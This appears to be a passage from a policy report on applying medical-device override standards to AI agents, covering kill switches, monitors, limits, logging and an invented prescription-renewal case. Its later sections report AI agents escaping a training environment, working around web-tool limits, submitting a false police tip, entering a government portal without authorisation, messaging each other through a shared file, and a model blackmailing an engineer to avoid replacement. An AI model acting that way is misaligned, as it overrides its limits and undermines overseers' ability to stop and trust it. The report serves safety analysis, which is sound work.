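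In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. A month earlier, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had asked for information on securing agents, including human approval of consequential actions and ways to undo unwanted ones. NIST does not regulate companies, but its work could matter as ISO standards do for machinery if a regulator later recognises a resulting standard.

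The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence open from December 2025 to February 2026, the commission asked, among other things, how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility. The call covered healthcare AI as a whole and did not specifically propose approval or interruption of agents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices under its supervision before wider use.

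On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a clinic should establish what the agent does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The AMA holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and an agent's authority can grow or shrink with its results. Utah's prescribing pilots work similarly, with a state office deciding when the software may advance.

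### Whether agents should need approval like devices

The argument for approval before sale is strongest where an agent treats patients, because a faulty agent can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it before anyone realizes the cases are connected. Approval makes one company produce evidence in advance, define what the product is for, and take responsibility for later changes. The maker of IDx-DR had to meet that standard, and there is no obvious reason software that orders drugs should face a lower one.

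The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents technology companies, doubts that rules designed for physical devices will work for products that change so often. In a letter to the FDA written before the discussion paper, CTA warned that adopting those rules directly could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and delay safety updates. A manufacturer can leave a pump's design unchanged for years, but an agent that depends on another company's model may change next week, and its old version may be more dangerous than the new one.

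The FDA can approve a plan for future changes together with the product, which lets the manufacturer make the listed changes without a new application. Such a plan works for changes that the manufacturer controls and can describe. It works less well when a supplier replaces the model that the product runs on, so the FDA asks about contracts and technical controls that would detect such a change.

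Strict approval could also drive people towards unapproved products. If a company needs two years to get a medical agent approved, patients and doctors may instead ask a general assistant whose vendor makes no medical claims. That assistant would not have passed the tests required of the approved agent, such as whether it stays within its task and recognises an emergency. Defenders of approval can fairly reply that regulators should police general assistants more closely, but no regulator could examine every task a general-purpose agent might do, because neither the vendor nor the user knows all of them.

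Requiring approval for particular actions would be more practical. A law could bar software from ordering a prescription drug for a patient without evidence that it does so safely, whatever the vendor calls the product. The care robot's agent would need approval to lift a resident but not to fetch her glasses, and the office assistant could keep booking meetings without review. Advice would remain difficult, because the assistant only answers the employee's question about ibuprofen, and she decides for herself whether to take the pill.

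## Which override requirements can be built into AI agents

A law that required evidence before software could order a drug would still not specify what the software must contain. Device engineers mostly agree on what to include: a stop control, a fallback mode, limits on output, criteria for starting and ending automatic operation, a log, and proof that people can take over. Each has a counterpart in software, and AI companies have begun to build several of these counterparts, mostly after their own agents caused trouble in 2026.

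The closest thing to a device standard for AI is ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), technical specification TS 8200. It consists mainly of guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Canada has adopted it, and CSA publishes it under the same title.

Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be a person or another system, so a system could meet the specification without any human override. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

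An insulin pump meets both conditions, since it displays the glucose level and the dose and obeys a stop command. Most agents obey commands too, but it is less obvious what state an agent is in when it has read a patient's chart and written half an email. The specification recommends that designers define a set of states that are meaningful to the task, can be observed from outside and last long enough to test. An agent that orders drugs might have the states "gathering information", "waiting for approval" and "order sent but not confirmed".

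The last of these matters because TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. If the connection drops just after the agent sends an order, the agent may have no record of whether the pharmacy received it. Resending the order could double the supply, and doing nothing could leave the patient without her medicine, so somebody has to check.

### Stopping the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection from a model's training to its public release. One part is a central stop system for research, which OpenAI presents separately in *Control Room*. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

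In the system described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop instruction, Control Room denies permission. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the number of requests.

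Two of the design choices resemble those used in machinery. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models, because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs and some of it might fail to stop. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs lose access to the models, much as an industrial robot stops when a worker lets go of an enabling switch. Stopping by default is sensible for research but would be dangerous for a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure.

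According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, however, the program around the model may keep running after the model stops. If that program already holds 500 finished emails, it could presumably still send them. European machinery law requires a stop control to also halt related equipment that could be dangerous, and the equivalent for an AI agent would be to cut off its tools as well. Control Room also covers only research systems, and OpenAI has other ways to take down its public models. Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed kill switches too, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

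The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job, which can take far longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions* reports that an automatic stop should have ended the run but did not work as intended.

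OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later. Had it been in use that day, the last step would have taken half a minute out of the two and a half hours. Misread alerts may have caused some of the remaining delay. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found alerts that reviewers or software had misinterpreted. When an agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, they treated this as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached the outside service.

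A protective stop avoids some of this delay because it needs no human decision. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a light curtain in front of a press, it acts before the harm occurs, which is necessary when nobody can undo the action.

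OpenAI uses a gentler version for agents that work for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm is false. The weakness is that the user is also waiting for the result, and someone who has had four false alarms that week and has a deadline in an hour will be tempted to press "continue".

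### Limits, handovers and logs

A pump's dose limit applies whatever the controller calculates, and an agent's limits can work the same way if they are built into the software that carries out its actions. A pharmacy connection that accepts no more than 30 orders an hour will reject the thirty-first, whatever reasons the agent gives. A written instruction telling the model to place no more than 30 orders an hour is much weaker. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions and had to train them to do better.

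Existing limits mostly concern which actions an agent may take. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic has heavily restricted what its models can do with some of its web tools and has moved some tests offline. Limits on quantity, such as a maximum rate or total, are just as easy to program, but somebody has to choose the numbers for each task.

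OpenAI has a rough equivalent of entrance criteria. Every research job that uses agents needs an approved "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Approval comes before the job starts and covers all of it, whereas a sedation pump checks for a clean sensor signal with every patient.

TS 8200 separates the handover at the end into two steps, in which one controller releases the controls and another takes them over. Software can easily do the first without the second. If an agent returns a case to a clinic at six in the evening and the clinic closed at five, nobody is responsible for the case until morning. An agent should therefore keep responsibility for a case until a named person accepts it, or at least send an alert if nobody does.

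Agents leave a written record of almost everything they do, which makes logging seem the easiest requirement to build in, but there can be too many records for people to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which had been in the logs for seven months when staff found it in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first filter flagged 9.2 million of them. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so Claude reviewed them. This wider search found nothing else as serious.

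Companies seem to have tested takeover least of all the requirements. OpenAI replayed some earlier situations in which its model had misbehaved, and the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. This tested the monitor, but not whether a user can make sense of a paused session. In California, a panel of experts advised in November 2026 that developers of large AI systems should have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Such a demonstration would be useful, but it wouldn't show that anyone can finish the system's work once it has stopped.

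| Device requirement | In a software agent | What exists | What these examples lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | A command that cuts the agent off from its model and tools | OpenAI's stop for research jobs | A way to halt actions already in a queue or in another company's system |
| Fallback mode | Fixed rules, or reading without acting | Monitors that pause a session or end a task | A reduced service that keeps urgent work going |
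| Limits on output | Caps on the kind, number and size of actions | Restricted web tools at Anthropic | Agreed numbers for particular tasks |
| Entrance criteria | Checks on data, tools and staff before each case | Approval of whole research jobs | Checks for the individual case |
| Exit criteria | A summary of what is done, what is pending and how long it can wait | Alerts, and session records the user can inspect | Confirmation that a person has accepted the case |
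| Logging | A record of actions, inputs and interventions | Transcripts in the hundreds of millions | Review soon enough to limit the harm |
| Tested takeover | Planted faults, timed until staff have corrected them | Replays that test the monitor | Measurements of the people |

### An agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to renew 200 prescriptions a day and send patients messages about them. This invented example shows what the requirements would mean in practice.

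The clinic sets these limits and enforces them in the software that connects the agent to the pharmacy and the messaging system:

- The agent may renew only drugs on a fixed list, at the daily dose already in the record, for at most 90 days.
- It may send no more than 30 orders an hour and 250 a day, counted across all copies of the agent.
- It may send each patient two messages a day, and only about a renewal.
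- It may not delete or change anything in the patient's record.

Before each renewal, the software checks that the patient has confirmed her identity, that her medication list is current, that any blood test the drug requires is recent enough, and that a clinician is on duty to receive cases. If a check fails, the agent does not start the renewal.

A single case goes back to the clinician when the patient mentions a new symptom or a pregnancy, two records give different doses, the patient asks for a person, or the pharmacy does not confirm an order. Every case goes back when, for example, the connection to the patient records fails or pharmacists query twice as many orders as usual in a day. The clinician then sees what the agent has ordered, what it has told the patient, why it stopped, and how many days of medicine the patient has left, which shows how long the case can wait.

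In the safe state, the agent sends no orders or messages. Patients who write to the clinic get a fixed reply that says a person will answer and gives a telephone number for urgent problems. Waiting cases appear in order of how soon each patient will run out.

This state is safe only for a while. Suppose the clinicians can handle 100 renewals a day by hand, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and patients ask a week before they run out. After seven days the backlog is 700 cases, which is a week's work, so anyone who asks later will run out before a clinician reaches their request. The clinic therefore has about a week to repair the agent or bring in more staff, compared with five minutes in the sedation pump example. But a patient who wrote on the first day with one tablet left needs an answer straight away, so the list must put patients with the shortest supply first.

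### What a stop can undo after 200 messages

One morning the pharmacy switches a blood-pressure drug from 5 mg to 10 mg tablets. The agent keeps telling patients and the pharmacy "two tablets a day", which is now double the intended dose. The clinic's limits do not catch the error because the drug is on the list, the daily dose in the record has not changed, and the agent is working at its normal pace of 25 renewals an hour. At five o'clock a pharmacist notices and calls, and a nurse stops the agent. By then it has sent 200 wrong messages.

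| Situation at five o'clock | Patients | What staff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy has not filled the order | 60 | Cancel it and send a correct one |
| The tablets are waiting at the counter | 90 | Ask the pharmacist to relabel them and explain the change |
| The patient has the tablets at home but has taken none | 30 | Phone her before the next dose |
| The patient has taken a double dose | 20 | Ask about dizziness or fainting, and prevent a second double dose |

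The stop prevents further messages but does nothing for the 200 patients who have already received one. Staff have to do everything in the right-hand column themselves. They can fully reverse the 60 unfilled orders, but not the 20 double doses. All 200 patients still have a message from their clinic telling them to take two tablets, so each needs a correction, including those whose orders staff have cancelled.

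To send the correction, staff need the log and the messaging system, and a badly designed stop might take away either one. Without the log's list of recipients, they would have to warn every patient on the drug. If the nurse's command shuts down all messages from the clinic, it also blocks the correction. The machinery standard ISO 13850 addresses a similar problem by requiring that an emergency stop not impair the release of a trapped person.

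A text message may not be enough for the 50 patients who have the tablets at home, since it would contradict an earlier one from the same sender. Phoning them at six minutes a call would take one nurse five hours, or three nurses an hour and 40 minutes. Their next dose is probably tomorrow morning, so the clinic has time to reach them if someone starts now, but not if the alert goes unread overnight.

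A faster stop would barely have helped, because the agent sends 25 messages an hour, or one every 144 seconds, and would probably send none during a stop that takes 35 seconds. Holding each message for an hour before sending it would have protected 25 patients. A rule that the agent must wait for a pharmacist's check after the first 20 renewals of any new product would have protected 180. The clinic can easily add that rule now, but to have had it in place beforehand, it would have had to foresee the problem with tablet sizes.

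### Where the comparison weakens

The prescription agent has one job, but its safe state lasts only a week. An agent with many jobs has no single safe state. Stopping it while it drafts a letter may be harmless, but stopping it while it switches a patient to another drug may cause harm if it has cancelled the old prescription and not yet ordered the new one. Database engineers solve this problem by ensuring that either both steps happen or neither does, and TS 8200 defines such operations. But the clinic cannot impose this on a pharmacy that runs its own computer system.

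Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions also assumes that the agent can tell which actions are irreversible. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The manufacturer of a bone-milling robot defines the point at which it starts to cut, but a website's designers decide which button is final and can change it at any time.

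Many copies of an agent can also act at once. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and that agents take large numbers of actions in training that nobody reviews individually. The clinic counts orders from all copies together because a cap of 30 an hour for each copy would let 100 copies place 3,000. Copies may also interact in ways nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through a shared file service.

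How fast an agent works is partly a choice. An agent that can send 50 messages a second would send 1,750 in the 35 seconds before a stop took effect, and a person who spent half a minute reading each one would need more than 14 hours to check them. Patients don't need their renewals that quickly, so the clinic can slow the agent enough for people to catch its mistakes. A pump that must correct a falling blood pressure can't be slowed in this way. Slowing an agent is also harder if it was bought for its speed, as one that monitors a network for intruders might be.

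Worst-case testing is harder to apply to AI agents. A vasopressor pump's only output is a drug dose, and an engineer can simulate how it responds to thousands of combinations of bleeding, sensor error and delay. An agent produces text and actions in situations that other people create, so engineers have no comparable list of conditions to combine. OpenAI writes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it therefore combines testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause.

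A vasopressor pump stays at its maximum rate even when its formula gives a higher one, but AI agents can work around their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that reached data behind a fee or an access token, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and used link-shortening services to get round limits in a web tool. In most of these cases, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the report, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and the cases come from tests and internal use, so they do not show how often this happens. Still, they show that a limit may need to cover every route to an action. For example, a clinic that blocks an agent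 from placing orders through the pharmacy connection would also need to block it from ordering through the pharmacy's web form.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip there on 18 July 2026 while working through example tasks on random web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A limit on submitting forms would have helped more than a stop control, because the submission took only moments and nobody knew it was happening. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Mediafax reports a similar delay at OpenAI, which discovered on 11 August that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal for medical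 services without authorisation on 18 June.

Some experiments have also found models acting to avoid being stopped, a hazard that device standards do not address. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports one such case, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests.

### Whether device standards help or mislead

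Anyone arguing that device standards transfer well to AI agents could rely heavily on OpenAI's training run of 20 September. The detector worked and a person was looking at the alert within minutes, but the run still went on for more than two hours because an automatic stop failed and the manual one came late. Device engineers have dealt with this kind of failure for decades by adding up the times for detecting, noticing, deciding and acting, and by testing the whole chain under realistic conditions. A drill during the ordinary working week might have exposed the broken automatic stop before it was needed.

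A cap on orders, a log and a stop outside the agent's own code can all work without anyone understanding the model. AI companies have arrived at much the same features, including stopping the agent if the stop system itself fails. OpenAI took the idea of safety cases directly from other safety-critical industries.

A sceptic would reply that device standards work because a device has a narrow use. Its manufacturer knows what it delivers, to whom, and roughly how it can do harm, so a list of safeguards can cover most of the danger. A general-purpose agent could have every safeguard on the list and still cause an injury through an action the list doesn't cover. The clinic's agent respected all its limits while it told 200 people to take twice their dose. An agent with access to email, files and a web browser can go wrong in far more ways, and may look for a way round a limit that keeps it from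 finishing its task. If a regulator certified such an agent because it had a stop button, a log and a fallback mode, buyers might supervise it less closely, which is Green's objection to oversight rules.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives the sceptic some support. The company treats safety cases as a goal to work towards, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A developer whose next model is more capable has to check whether the old limits still hold, whereas a pump manufacturer can rely on last year's tests if the pump has not changed.

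Each argument is sound for a different kind of agent. The device requirements fit the prescription agent well because it can do only four or five things, all through connections that the clinic controls. The tablet error is the sort of fault that a pump manufacturer would also find in use and then design out. The requirements fit an office assistant with open access to the web badly, because nobody can write down its limits in advance. The clinic can influence which kind of agent it has. Removing the browser and the general email account from an agent that only renews prescriptions would make it somewhat less convenient, but the clinic could then test it.
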